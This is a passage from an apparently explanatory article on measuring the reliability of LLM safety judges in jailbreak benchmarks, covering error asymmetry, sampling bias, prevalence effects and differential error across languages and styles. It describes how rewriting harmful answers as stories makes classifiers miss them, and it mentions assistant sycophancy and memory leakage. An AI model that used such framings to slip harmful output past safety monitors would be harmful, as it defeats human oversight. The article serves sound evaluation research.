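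| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 94% | 0.28 | 76 | 233 | 52% | 5% |

The kappa of 0.78 is published, and the others are calculated from the counts. Kappa does identify the poor judge in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, although its value also depends on how common unsafe responses are. But it is nearly the same for the judge that missed 13% of unsafe responses and the one that missed 1%.

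Judges can err in opposite directions even on the same benchmark. In *UDHRBench*, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms under every prompt. With one prompt, Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false alarm. ChatGPT raised false alarms more often than it missed violations under every prompt.

### Four judges on the same responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 HarmBench responses, with the majority vote of three people as the human reference. One judge was HarmBench's own trained classifier, and the others were small open-weight chat models with a short written prompt. Gao reports precision, sensitivity (under its other name, recall) and accuracy. Together these imply that humans called 270 of the responses unsafe, and they allow a reader to reconstruct each judge's errors:

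| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Missed harms | False alarms | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 7 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 95 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 223 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 254 | 2 | 3% |

By the human reference, the attack success rate is 45%. The same responses could therefore support a claim that the attacks succeed about half the time or almost never. Accuracy does little to reveal this discrepancy. Qwen2.5-3B missed 94% of the unsafe responses but still classified 57% of the sample correctly, because more than half of the responses were safe. In such extreme cases, phi and kappa do differ noticeably. For Qwen2.5-7B, phi is 0.30 and kappa is 0.18.

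Gao's conclusion that the classifier and the chat models fail in opposite ways holds for the two Qwen models but not for Phi-3.5-mini, which had both lower precision and lower sensitivity than the classifier. The comparison also favours the classifier, since HarmBench's developers assembled these responses to validate it. Gao did not tune the chat models' prompts or test any leading model, whereas in the RAND study GPT-4.1 came close to the human votes on HarmBench responses. Gao's results are therefore good evidence that the choice of judge can change a benchmark's result completely, but not that chat models in general miss most harmful responses.

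### Testing whether the errors lean one way

A researcher who finds more missed harms than false alarms needs to know whether chance could explain the difference. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the responses on which judge and human disagree. If both tend to flag the same share of responses, each disagreement is equally likely to be a missed harm or a false alarm, as with a coin toss. For larger samples the test statistic is

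$$\chi^2 = \frac{(FN-FP)^2}{FN+FP}$$

and for small ones the researcher can calculate the probability directly from the binomial distribution. Getting a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 by chance has a probability of about 0.002, so the judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* almost certainly flags less than humans do on samples of this kind. For the four missed harms and no false alarms in *Reading Scene States*, the probability is 0.125, so 50 responses are too few to establish that the judge generally flags less than people.

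The test compares flagging rates, not error rates. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, the judge missed 26 harms and raised 10 false alarms, a split with a probability of about 0.01, even though it misjudged about 13% of unsafe responses and about 13% of safe ones. There were more missed harms because the sample contained more unsafe responses.

A non-significant result is not evidence of a good judge either. A judge that missed 40 harms and raised 40 false alarms would get the best possible result because the two counts are equal, just as large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a paired t-test.

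Researchers can use the same test to compare two judges on the same responses, by counting how often each was right when the other was wrong. GPT-4o-mini judged four more of the 200 responses correctly than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The case most favourable to GPT-4o-mini is that it was right on four responses that Haiku got wrong, and the reverse never happened. Even then, the probability would be 0.125, so the lead is too small to show that GPT-4o-mini is more accurate.

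### What each error costs

To choose between a lenient and a strict judge, a researcher has to decide how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm. If a missed harm costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, the average cost per response is

$$\text{cost} = c_m\,\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity}) + c_f\,(1-\pi)\,(1-\text{specificity})$$

where $\pi$ is the share of responses that are unsafe. For the two invented judges, the strict one is cheaper if

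$$\frac{c_m}{c_f} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

When half of the responses are unsafe, the strict judge is better if a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. When 1% are unsafe, it is better only if a missed harm is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting may be reasonable for help with a biological weapon but not for a rude joke. The strict judge can therefore be the right choice for a set of jailbreak attempts but the wrong one for ordinary user traffic.

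In a benchmark, the main risk of either error is a wrong conclusion. *LLM Judges Fail to Reliably Measure Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that false alarms can make an attack seem to improve, while a model can appear robust because its style of answering leads the judge to miss harms. *JADES* (2025), which introduces a new method of scoring jailbreaks, suggests how large the distortion could be. It rescored one attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the success rate fell from 93% to 69%. The JADES scorer is also automated and is supported partly by its 98.5% agreement with humans, so part of the drop could be harms that it missed.

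### Is over-flagging the safer fault?

If people review whatever a safety judge flags and missed harms could be severe, a judge that flags too much is usually better than one that flags too little, because people can correct false alarms more easily than missed harms. In the validation by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, someone who read the 287 replies that the judge had flagged would find all 112 false alarms, but would have to read the other 568 replies to find the two missed violations.

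Most benchmarks publish the judge's verdicts without such a review, and then which fault is safer depends on the claim. A developer who claims that a model is safe has a stronger case if the judge is strict, because the true rate of harm is probably lower than the published one. A researcher who claims that an attack works has a stronger case if the judge is lenient. *Reading Scene States* claims that an attack works, and the harms its judge misses lower the measured success rate. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also report a danger, but their judge is strict, so their violation rates are less certain than its high sensitivity might suggest. They argue that the upward trend in violations is still real, because none of the judge's faults depends on how much memory the assistant has accumulated.

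False alarms can also do damage if a developer trains a model to satisfy the judge. An assistant trained to satisfy the judge in that study could learn to withhold students' own records from them. Its safety score would then rise on any benchmark that used the same judge, although the assistant had only become less useful.

A judge can raise many false alarms and still miss most of the harm. The judge in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* raised three times as many false alarms as it missed harms, but it missed more than half of the harmful cases. Two language models sorted its errors by cause and attributed 143 of the false alarms to a reaction to particular words, and 63 of the 76 missed harms to an educational or explanatory framing. Making this judge stricter about alarming words would probably add false alarms without catching many of the harms it missed.

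Developers can partly control whether a judge errs toward missed violations or false alarms. In *UDHRBench*, Fanar missed as many as 20 violations for every false alarm, but only about 5 when the prompt included worked examples. The examples also reduced ChatGPT's imbalance, which was toward false alarms. They did not improve agreement for every judge, so a researcher who looked only at the agreement score could discard a prompt that had made the errors much less one-sided.

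## How the choice of validation sample changes the coefficient

A correlation depends on how much the cases in the sample vary, as the studies of blood pressure monitors showed. Kappa also depends on what share of the responses are unsafe. The same judge can therefore get very different coefficients on two sets of responses, even if its accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe responses are the same in both sets.

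### Narrow samples lower the correlation

Suppose again that the judge's scores follow a straight line in the human scores, $j = a + b\,h + \varepsilon$, and that the noise has a standard deviation (SD) of $\sigma_\varepsilon$. If the human scores in the sample have an SD of $\sigma_h$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_h}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_h^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

The invented judge has a slope of 0.7 and noise of 6 points, so its correlation with the human scores falls from 0.92 to 0.50 when the SD of those scores narrows from 20 to 5. This fall is due to range restriction, meaning that the responses in the narrower sample vary less in severity than those the judge will score in use.

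Researchers sometimes cite range restriction to explain a weak correlation. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge's scores with the average scores of 16 experts on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation was not significant for one dimension, how actionable an answer was. The paper attributes this to the judge and the experts both giving scores near the top of the scale. That explanation is plausible, but a judge that gave every answer the same high score would also have stayed close to the experts, so such data can't show whether the judge would recognise an answer that is hard to act on.

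The coefficient also depends on who rates the responses. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

### Thorndike's correction

Psychologists met range restriction in staff selection. An employer can compare test scores with later job performance only for the applicants it hired, and their test scores vary less than those of all applicants. Robert Thorndike set out the standard corrections in 1949. For a judge, let $r$ be the correlation in the validation sample, and let $u$ be the SD of human scores in the full set of responses divided by their SD in the sample. The estimated correlation in the full set is

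$$R = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+(u^2-1)\,r^2}}$$

The formula follows from the previous one, which can be rearranged as

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{b\,\sigma_h}{\sigma_\varepsilon}$$

Making the human scores $u$ times as spread out multiplies the right-hand side by $u$, and solving for the new correlation gives $R$. With $r = 0.50$ and $u = 4$, $R$ is 0.92, as expected for the invented judge.

The correction assumes that the relation is linear over the whole range and that the noise is the same at every level of severity. Harm scores may well violate the second assumption, because a plain refusal leaves a judge less room for error than a half-helpful answer. The formula also assumes that the researcher selected responses by their human scores. If the researcher used the judge's scores instead, $u$ must be the ratio of the judge's SDs. If the researcher used something else, such as another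 judge's verdict, neither version is correct in general.

The correction also requires knowing the spread of human scores in the full set, which people have usually not rated. Nor can it add information that a small sample lacks. With 50 responses and a correlation of 0.50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68, and after correction it still runs from 0.73 to 0.97. Estimating the slope and the noise is more useful because, under the same assumptions, they do not depend on the spread.

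### Easy responses raise the correlation

By the same algebra, adding extreme responses to the validation sample raises the correlation. Suppose a researcher validates the invented judge on 100 borderline responses, which humans score at 50 on average with an SD of 5. The correlation is 0.50. The researcher then adds five obvious refusals, which humans score at 5, and five blatantly harmful answers, which they score at 95. The correlation rises to 0.86, although the judge's scores for the 100 borderline responses have not changed. Spearman's correlation rises less, from about 0.49 to 0.61, because an extreme response can be only one rank beyond its neighbour.

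Easy responses belong in the sample if the benchmark contains them in the same proportion. The correlation is then accurate for the benchmark as a whole, but it mostly reflects the judge's ability to tell refusals from harmful instructions. Few people doubt that ability, and the coefficient is of little use to a reader who wants to know how well the judge rates borderline responses.

Researchers can also deliberately widen the range of scores. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people rate 300 model responses and compared their ratings with those of three language-model judges. Contreras sampled responses with low, middle and high judge scores, and warns that this wider range improves the agreement statistics.

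### Correlations between model averages

Many papers correlate the average scores of whole models instead of scores for single responses. Researchers in machine translation did this for years, and their experience shows how much a few unusual systems can matter. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation, organisers ranked automatic metrics by how well their scores for translation systems correlated with human scores. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the 2019 results. For English to German there were 22 systems, two of them far worse than the rest:

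| Metric | Correlation, all 22 systems | Correlation without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2's scores distinguished a terrible system from the rest but gave no information about the order of the other 20, so its correlation of 0.92 would have misled anyone choosing between two good systems. An outlier can also lower the correlation of a good metric. For Gujarati to English, most metrics scored one poor system too high, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because scoring an outlier wrongly is evidence about the metric.

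Correlations computed over very small groups of systems were erratic. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 across the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 across the top four.

Averaging also raises the correlation in its own right, because random errors cancel. If the judge scores $n$ responses from each model and the models' true averages have an SD of $\tau$, the correlation between averages is

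$$r_{\text{model}} = \frac{b\,\tau}{\sqrt{b^2\tau^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}}$$

For the invented judge, with $\tau = 5$ and 100 responses per model, the correlation is 0.99, compared with 0.50 across single responses with the same SD of 5. The formula assumes that errors on different responses are independent. If the judge favours some models, averaging more responses does not remove that part of its error.

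*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark, reports both kinds of figure. It tests how often assistants misuse what they remember about a user, either by bringing it into unrelated conversations (leakage) or by telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Six annotators supplied 150 ratings, from which the researchers estimated how strongly people preferred each of eight models. These preference scores correlated with the failure rates measured by the judge at −0.90 for leakage and −0.88 for sycophancy. The correlations are negative because a better model has a higher preference score and a lower failure rate.

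On single responses, the agreement was more modest:

| | Leakage (52 responses) | Sycophancy (50 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score from 1 to 5 | 54% | 54% |
| Within one point | 88% | 84% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Same pass/fail verdict | 79% | 78% |

Weighted kappa is a version of kappa for graded scores that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The published precision and sensitivity for leakage imply that the judge marked 25 of the 52 responses as failures (48%) and the annotator marked 20 (38%). A correlation between models would not reveal this gap.

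Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the automated metric is a reliable proxy for human judgment. The correlations support this for a rough ranking of very different models. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the leakage correlation runs from about −0.98 to −0.52. The sycophancy correlation may also depend heavily on one model. GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of the sycophancy cases, while the next-best of the benchmark's 18 models failed on 82% and the median was 98%. Recalculating the correlation without GPT-5.2 would show whether the judge can rank the others.

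Contreras provides a closer comparison because both sets of correlations use the same 300 responses. For five traits, such as how far a model held back from a request, human and judge ratings correlated at 0.14 to 0.60 across responses and 0.38 to 0.78 across the 25 models.

Averages don't guarantee a high correlation, however. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compared GPT-4o's marking of open-ended exam answers with two people's marking. Across models, the correlation was 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. The Japanese test had only four such questions, and the models all scored near 25% by the human marks, so there was little data and little variation between models to detect.

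### Prevalence and kappa

For safe/unsafe labels, prevalence has much the same role as spread. A sample varies most when half of its responses are unsafe, and very little when almost all are safe. Cohen's kappa can be written in terms of sensitivity ($Se$), specificity ($Sp$) and prevalence ($\pi$):

$$\kappa = \frac{2\pi(1-\pi)(Se+Sp-1)}{\pi(1-\hat\pi)+\hat\pi(1-\pi)}, \qquad \hat\pi = \pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

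where $\hat\pi$ is the share of responses that the judge flags. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, this gives:

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.72 | 69% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 8% |

By the usual convention for kappa, this judge's agreement with humans is "substantial" at a prevalence of 50% but only "moderate" at 5%. At 5%, two out of three flags are false alarms, so a low coefficient fairly describes the judge on those responses, although some statisticians regard kappa's dependence on prevalence as a defect. A kappa measured at one prevalence does not necessarily hold at another.

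Comparing kappas from samples with different prevalence is also a mistake. The judge in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* missed about half of the harmful cases and had a kappa of 0.28 at a prevalence of about 3%. With the same error rates, its kappa on a balanced sample would be 0.43. The judge in the table that misses only 10% of harms has the same kappa at a prevalence of 5%.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on how difficult the responses are, though not on prevalence alone. Suppose a judge correctly passes 99.9% of plain refusals but only 70% of other safe answers. Its specificity is 97% if nine in ten safe responses are refusals, and 85% if half of them are. Adding refusals to a sample therefore raises the judge's measured specificity, just as adding easy responses raises a correlation.

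### Validation becomes harder as models become safer

When developers reduce the share of unsafe answers a model gives, that share also falls in any random validation sample. In *MUSE*, six models fully complied with an average of only 3.1% of direct harmful requests. *MUSE* compares its judge with the classifier WildGuard on 1,175 responses to such requests. The two agreed on 98.3% of the responses, but kappa was only 0.65.

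WildGuard and the judge agreed almost perfectly about refusals but differed on about half of the responses that make up the attack success rate. They disagreed on 20 responses, and WildGuard flagged only two that the judge had not. With a kappa of 0.65, this implies that the judge counted about 37 responses as full compliance and that WildGuard flagged only 19 of them. The paper describes the agreement between the two systems as substantial corroboration of the judge, but the comparison includes no human labels, so it can't show which system was right.

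At this prevalence, a random sample of 200 responses would contain about six unsafe ones. Even if the judge caught all six, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 54% to 100%. The new model's unsafe responses may also be less blatant than those of older models, which would lower the judge's sensitivity. A kappa of 0.80 from a balanced sample of an older model's responses is therefore weak evidence of how well the same judge would perform on a new model.

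Researchers can find more unsafe responses by using a judge to search for them. This saves a lot of labelling, but it changes what the results mean.

### Responses that a judge had already flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), subtitled *LLM Judges Fail to Reliably Measure Adversarial Robustness*, reports some of the lowest accuracy figures for safety judges. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models, ranging from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, both directly and with four kinds of attack. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT evaluator scored every answer from 0 to 1, and people labelled only answers that scored above 0.5.

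This produced 6,642 human labels. The researchers supplied 2,370, and outside annotators who had passed a ten-question test supplied 4,272. They scored each answer from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. The researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful/harmless labels.

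They then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many results were close to that. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. On average, answers from the larger models were slightly easier to judge, and accuracy also varied by attack and type of harm. The average combination has about 137 answers, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and small differences between combinations mean little.

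A judge can have low accuracy simply because its threshold is too high or too low. To check this, the paper reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For JailJudge on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have made JailJudge accurate on that model's answers.

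Some numbers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are inconsistent. One passage gives 6,442 labels, but the two batches add up to 6,642, which is also the number in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version. The paper also describes the sample as containing 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The percentages are almost certainly swapped, because the paper reports that the number of answers falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, so harmless answers (scores 1 and 2) must make up at least 40% of the sample. The judges' average accuracy on all 100 requests is 57% in the text but 53% in a figure caption. The ICML abstract gives neither the percentages nor the average accuracy, so it can't settle those two points.

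These judges may still be useful on ordinary benchmark responses, despite their near-chance results on this sample. The sample contains only answers that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, so most plain refusals are missing. StrongREJECT misclassified every harmless answer in the sample, and other judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on all responses. The second judge repeats 80% of the first judge's false alarms and flags 95% of the harmful responses that the first one caught. On a sample of responses flagged by the first judge, half harmful and half harmless, the second correctly classifies 95% of the harmful ones but only 20% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 57.5% on this sample, compared with 90% on all responses. If the two judges' errors were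 independent, the second judge's accuracy would be 90% on both.

This is consistent with the HarmBench classifier's 90% accuracy in Gao's comparison, which used responses that had not been filtered by any judge's verdict. Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because those responses came from the classifier's own validation set.

The study is still important evidence about judge-flagged responses, which researchers count as successful attacks. If the corrected percentages are right, people considered only 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged in this sample to be harmful, and the other judges were little help in identifying which ones. Unanimity didn't help much either, and on some requests the four judges nearly always agreed but were usually wrong. The paper's claim that judges perform only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore justified for flagged answers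 to attacks like these, but not for safety evaluation in general.

The researchers chose this design because some attacks make thousands of attempts per request, and nearly all the unflagged answers are harmless. Labelling all of these answers would have used up the budget, but labelling a small random sample of them would have let the researchers estimate how the judges perform on the full set.

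### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a patient's chance of receiving the definitive test depends on the result of the test under study. If doctors mainly biopsy patients with a positive scan, they find few of the cancers the scan missed. The scan's sensitivity then looks too high and its specificity too low.

The problem also occurs when researchers use the judge's labels to choose which responses people check. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, people labeled as unsafe 99 of the 100 flagged responses and 13 of the 100 unflagged ones.

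Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for medical tests in 1983. For a judge, let $f$ be the share of all benchmark responses that it flags, $p_1$ the share of flagged responses that humans call unsafe, and $p_0$ the share of unflagged responses that humans call unsafe. Then

$$Se = \frac{f\,p_1}{f\,p_1+(1-f)\,p_0}, \qquad Sp = \frac{(1-f)(1-p_0)}{(1-f)(1-p_0)+f\,(1-p_1)}$$

In this example, $p_1$ is 0.99 and $p_0$ is 0.13, so the result depends on how often the judge flags a response in the full benchmark:

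| Share of all responses flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the sample | 88% | 99% |
| 30% | 77% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 46% | 99.9% |

If the judge flagged only 10% of the benchmark's responses, it would miss more than half of the harmful ones, even though its sensitivity in the validation sample was 88%. The correction requires people to check a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the unflagged ones. It can't work if they check no unflagged responses, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because $p_0$ is then unknown.

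Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, used a similar sample to validate GPT-4o as a judge. Three of the authors checked 76 responses that it had labelled safe and 76 that it had labelled unsafe. On average, they agreed with about 98% of the safe labels and 88% of the unsafe ones. The 88% is the judge's precision and the 98% is the equivalent figure for its safe labels, so neither figure measures sensitivity or specificity.

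Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the judge is stricter than people, because the annotators overturned more unsafe labels than safe ones. That holds for a sample with equal numbers of both labels. In a full benchmark, if the judge labels most responses safe, a small error rate among the safe labels can produce more errors than a larger rate among the unsafe labels. At the error rates the annotators found, missed harms outnumber false alarms whenever the judge flags less than about 13% of responses. It flagged about 9% of the answers from the paper's main model, so it may be slightly too lenient for that model. This estimate is very uncertain, because the three annotators together overturned only four safe labels.

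*MUSE* handles the problem better. Its validation sample contained 140 responses with both human and judge labels. The researchers had deliberately included 50 that the judge called full compliance and 50 that it called partial compliance, because a random sample would have consisted mostly of refusals. They then reweighted the results, giving each of the judge's labels the weight that it has in the full data. For full compliance against everything else, this changed the figures as follows:

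| | In the sample | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | about 0.8 |

The sample accuracy was calculated from the published precision and sensitivity, and the reweighted sensitivity from the reweighted kappa and precision. Accuracy rises because refusals are far more common in the full data than in the sample, and the judge rarely mistakes them for compliance. Precision does not change, because it covers only the responses that the judge labels as full compliance. More than four in ten of those responses are still false alarms by the human standard, even though accuracy is 98%.

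Sensitivity falls, as verification bias would predict. Humans found only two fully compliant responses among the 90 that the judge had labelled as something else, but each represents many more in the full data. The estimate of 0.8 therefore depends on two responses, and one more or one fewer would change it considerably. To measure how much harm a judge misses, researchers have to devote more of the human labelling to responses that the judge passed, even though most of them will be safe.

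## Disagreement concentrated in particular models, topics or languages

A judge can do well on a representative sample and still fail on one kind of response. Suppose a researcher validates a judge on 500 responses, 450 in English and 50 in another language, and human raters label half of the responses in each language unsafe.

| | Missed harms | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa | Attack success rate, judge |
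|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 of 225 | 9 of 225 | 96% | 0.92 | 50% |
| Other language | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 72% | 0.44 | 26% |
| All | 22 of 250 | 10 of 250 | 94% | 0.87 | 48% |

The judge misses more than half of the harmful responses in the second language, even though its overall figures would satisfy most readers. A benchmark that used this judge to compare the two languages would show attacks succeeding about half as often in the second, although the true rates are equal. Error that differs between the models or conditions being compared is called differential error.

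Pooling groups can also create a correlation that none of them has. Suppose that people score answers about petty fraud at 30 on average and answers about weapons at 70, and that the judge's averages are the same. Within each topic, both sets of scores have an SD of 10 and are unrelated to each other. If the sample contains equal numbers of both topics, the overall correlation is

$$r = \frac{\Delta_h\Delta_j/4}{\sqrt{(\sigma_h^2+\Delta_h^2/4)(\sigma_j^2+\Delta_j^2/4)}} = \frac{400}{100+400} = 0.80$$

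where $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences between the topic averages for humans and judge, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_j$ are the SDs within a topic. This judge distinguishes fraud from weapons but gives no information about which answer on weapons is worse. Pooling can lower a correlation too. If a judge matched the humans exactly on one topic and scored 20 points too low on another, and people scored both topics alike, the correlation would be 1 within each topic but 0.71 overall.

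### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, usually on a finger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged their accuracy mainly by the root mean square of their errors, with a limit of about three percentage points. Its 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to test at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more.

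A device could pass such a test and still be inaccurate for the smaller group. Suppose an oximeter's random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It has no bias in eight light-skinned people but reads an average of 3.5 points too high in two dark-skinned people. The root mean square error is 3.8 points for those two and 2.2 for all ten, so the device passes.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Michael Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests from the same hospital patients. It looked at readings of 92% to 96%, which usually reassure doctors. At the University of Michigan, the blood test showed oxygen saturation below 88% in 88 of 749 such measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In a second dataset from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

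These percentages are shares of reassuring readings that were wrong, so they also depend on how common low oxygen was in each group. A sicker group would have more of these errors even with an unbiased device. But Philip Bickler and colleagues had found in laboratory tests in 2005 that oximeters overestimated low saturation more in people with dark skin, so the devices were at least partly responsible for the difference.

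In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on oximeters that would raise the recommended number of test subjects to at least 150, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The draft also proposes limits on how much a device's average error may differ between skin tones. A manufacturer would have to show that its oximeter is accurate overall and performs similarly across groups.

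### Writing style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested whether the style of a response affects a judge's verdict. The test used 100 responses from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, half labelled unsafe and half safe by a majority of three human annotators. A language model rewrote each response as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. A person then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. These labels matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting had left the harm almost unchanged.

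Four classifiers judged every version. Each count below is out of 50 responses:

| Judge | Missed harms, original | Missed harms, news | Missed harms, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 26 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Storytelling raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate from 12% to 36%. Its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, because the classifier also produced fewer false positives. Bullet points made little difference to any judge.

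With 50 unsafe responses, not all of these changes are reliable. The HarmBench classifier's increase in missed responses would be significant on McNemar's test however the misses overlapped. WildGuard's increase would have a p-value of 0.06 even in the most favourable case, where it missed the same response as before plus five new ones. The study is good evidence that style alone can change a judge's error rate, but the four judges are old and current ones may react differently.

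A judge's sensitivity to style matters for benchmarks because models differ in how they write. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic or verbose phrasing could distort their verdicts on which of two sources was safer. A model that apologises before giving harmful instructions could therefore rank above an equally harmful model that doesn't.

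### Questions that the judge cannot answer

A judge may lack the knowledge to assess an answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered every question, and three experts marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers without a clear consensus.

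Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The researchers divided the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly itself. They also varied whether the judge saw a reference answer, and if so, whether the judge or an expert had written it. GPT-4o's kappa with the experts was:

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Expert's answer |
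|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

The questions GPT-4o got wrong were probably harder, which might make any grader less reliable. But an expert's answer raised kappa to 0.83 on those questions, so they were not too ambiguous to grade. Differences in prevalence can't explain the gap either, because every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer.

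Krumdick and colleagues measured correctness, not safety, but a safety judge may need similar knowledge, for example to decide whether instructions for making a toxin would work. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current models would answer more of these questions correctly. The problem would then appear on harder questions, including the ones a safety benchmark for advanced models is most likely to focus on.

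A judge may also have been trained too early to understand a request. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 prompts that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2025, by which time most of their judges' training data had ended. They tested 13 judges with and without a short explanation of the new term. The explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06 and Command-A's by 0.19, but slightly lowered Qwen3's. Explaining regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

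### Safety policies and separate criteria

Alloula and colleagues also tested whether judges follow a safety policy that differs from the one they learned in training. Under one modified policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, including a request for self-harm support services. On the multilingual prompts, these policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy was up to 15 percentage points lower under the new policies.

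The judges were about as accurate with an ordinary safety policy as with no policy, so a validation that uses such a policy can't show whether a judge followed the written criteria or applied its own.

Two further tests suggest that the judges could interpret the modified policies but had difficulty overriding what they had learned. When the researchers called the labels "A" and "B" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also followed an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The Claude models were an exception, misclassifying 15% to 35% of the harmful items that had nothing to do with sport.

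How developers train judges may be part of the cause. *Reliable to Expressive* (2026) argues that judges fine-tuned on a single fixed set of criteria tend to memorise surface signals, such as polite wording and standard refusal phrases, and become much less accurate when the criteria are reworded. That explanation fits purpose-built classifiers better than general-purpose models, which made up 10 of the 13 judges that Alloula and colleagues tested.

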